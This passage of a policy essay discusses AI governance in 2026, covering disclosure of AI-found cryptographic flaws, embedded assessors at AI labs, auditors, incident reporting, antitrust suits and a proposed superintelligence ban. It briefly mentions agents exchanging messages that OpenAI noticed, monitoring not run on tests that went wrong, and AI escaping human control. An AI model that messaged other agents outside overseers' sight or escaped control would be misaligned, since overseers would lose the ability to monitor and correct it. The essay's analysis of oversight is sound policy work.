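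There was a good argument for withholding the methods. If a hint was enough for Lorenc's team to find the PHP flaws overnight, naming an algorithm might save an attacker months. The argument for withholding the algorithm's name is weaker, because the NSA's published advice had already pointed experts towards a few candidates. Secrecy about the PHP flaws could also end when the repair came out, but secrecy about the encryption flaw has no natural end because replacing the world's encryption takes years.

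Anthropic had shown in July that it could publish such work in full when nothing in use was at risk. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher, and stated that neither affected systems in production. In December the companies could have withheld their method and still promised a date for publishing more. Soghoian proposes briefing independent cryptographers and letting them speak, which would give the public a judgement of the danger without revealing the method. But he cites a Reuters report that the NSA had already stopped the companies' AI research on cryptography and proposed security clearances for any that continues.

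The NSA's notice is vague but still deserves some weight, because warnings are more informative when they come from a source that seldom issues them. A mathematician told Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, that such a warning was "quite rare".

### Assessors, auditors and incident reports

Rules for good warnings work only if someone can check the warnings. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic, while preparing to sell shares to the public, had to both impress investors and reassure governments. Both could gain from alarm and from reassurance, so readers can't tell from the companies' interests which statements are true.

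One answer is to place outside assessors inside AI laboratories. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six people from METR much the same access as its own staff, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements of defined scope with METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations. The four organisations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

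The Neidorf trial supports this arrangement, since a neutral specialist could have prevented the prosecutors' mistake about the 911 file. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident were also useful, but they admitted that they drafted their report partly to avoid discouraging future invitations. An assessor who depends on the company for access will feel the same pressure. Publishing the number of redactions and the length of each delay would help readers judge how much that pressure affected the report.

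The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed in September 2026, relies on auditors. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The minimum standards for internal controls were not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies would be choosing auditors before anyone knew what the standards required. Auditors can still do useful work without a perfect standard. For example, an outsider with a checklist could have noticed that OpenAI was not running its monitoring software on the tests that went wrong.

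Incident reporting rules address a different weakness, which is that companies can keep quiet. Europe's AI Act requires companies to report only the serious incidents they know about. A rule that applies only after serious harm would not cover early signs, such as the messages between agents that OpenAI saw in May. Reports of such signs are worth having, and they need a central body to receive them, like the emergency response team set up after the Morris worm.

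The 1998 US law on Y2K disclosures probably produced more assurances than test results, so a reporting rule for AI agents should require specifics: the model and version, its instructions and permissions, what it did, and any indicators of compromise. Companies will object that this exposes trade secrets and invites lawsuits. Confidential reports to a public body, with a shorter version for the public, would address much of that objection.

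### Competition law and the proposed ban

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they claim that company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The theory has some merit, because customers lose when rivals agree to hold back their products, and a good reason for the agreement does not make it lawful. But several people can reach the same opinion about a danger without agreeing to do anything, and if stating that opinion brings a lawsuit, companies will warn less.

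Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Y2K precedent supports a limited measure, since the 1998 law eased antitrust worries about sharing information on faults, a much smaller step than agreeing to delay products. Guidance that protected the exchange of incident data and left joint slowdowns to legislators would cover most of what the old cases show to be useful.

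Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. In September 2026 they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, objected in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use.

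There is a serious case for including precursors in a ban. If a superintelligent system could escape human control, a ban that applied only once someone had built one would come too late. Companies would also be tempted to design around narrow wording. This argument does not depend on any past scare, because the harm might be impossible to repair.

The critics' case rests on how earlier vague prohibitions were used. Prosecutors stretched the wording of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and the Supreme Court did not narrow it until 35 years after the law passed. The bill's list of traits could also be applied too broadly if ordinary products share them. Checking products now on sale against each trait and publishing which ones the bill would forbid could settle much of the dispute. The sponsors could then openly defend banning those products or change the wording.

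Casar has since said that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) is a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban would still have to define the term carefully, because the leading laboratories already use AI to write most of their code.
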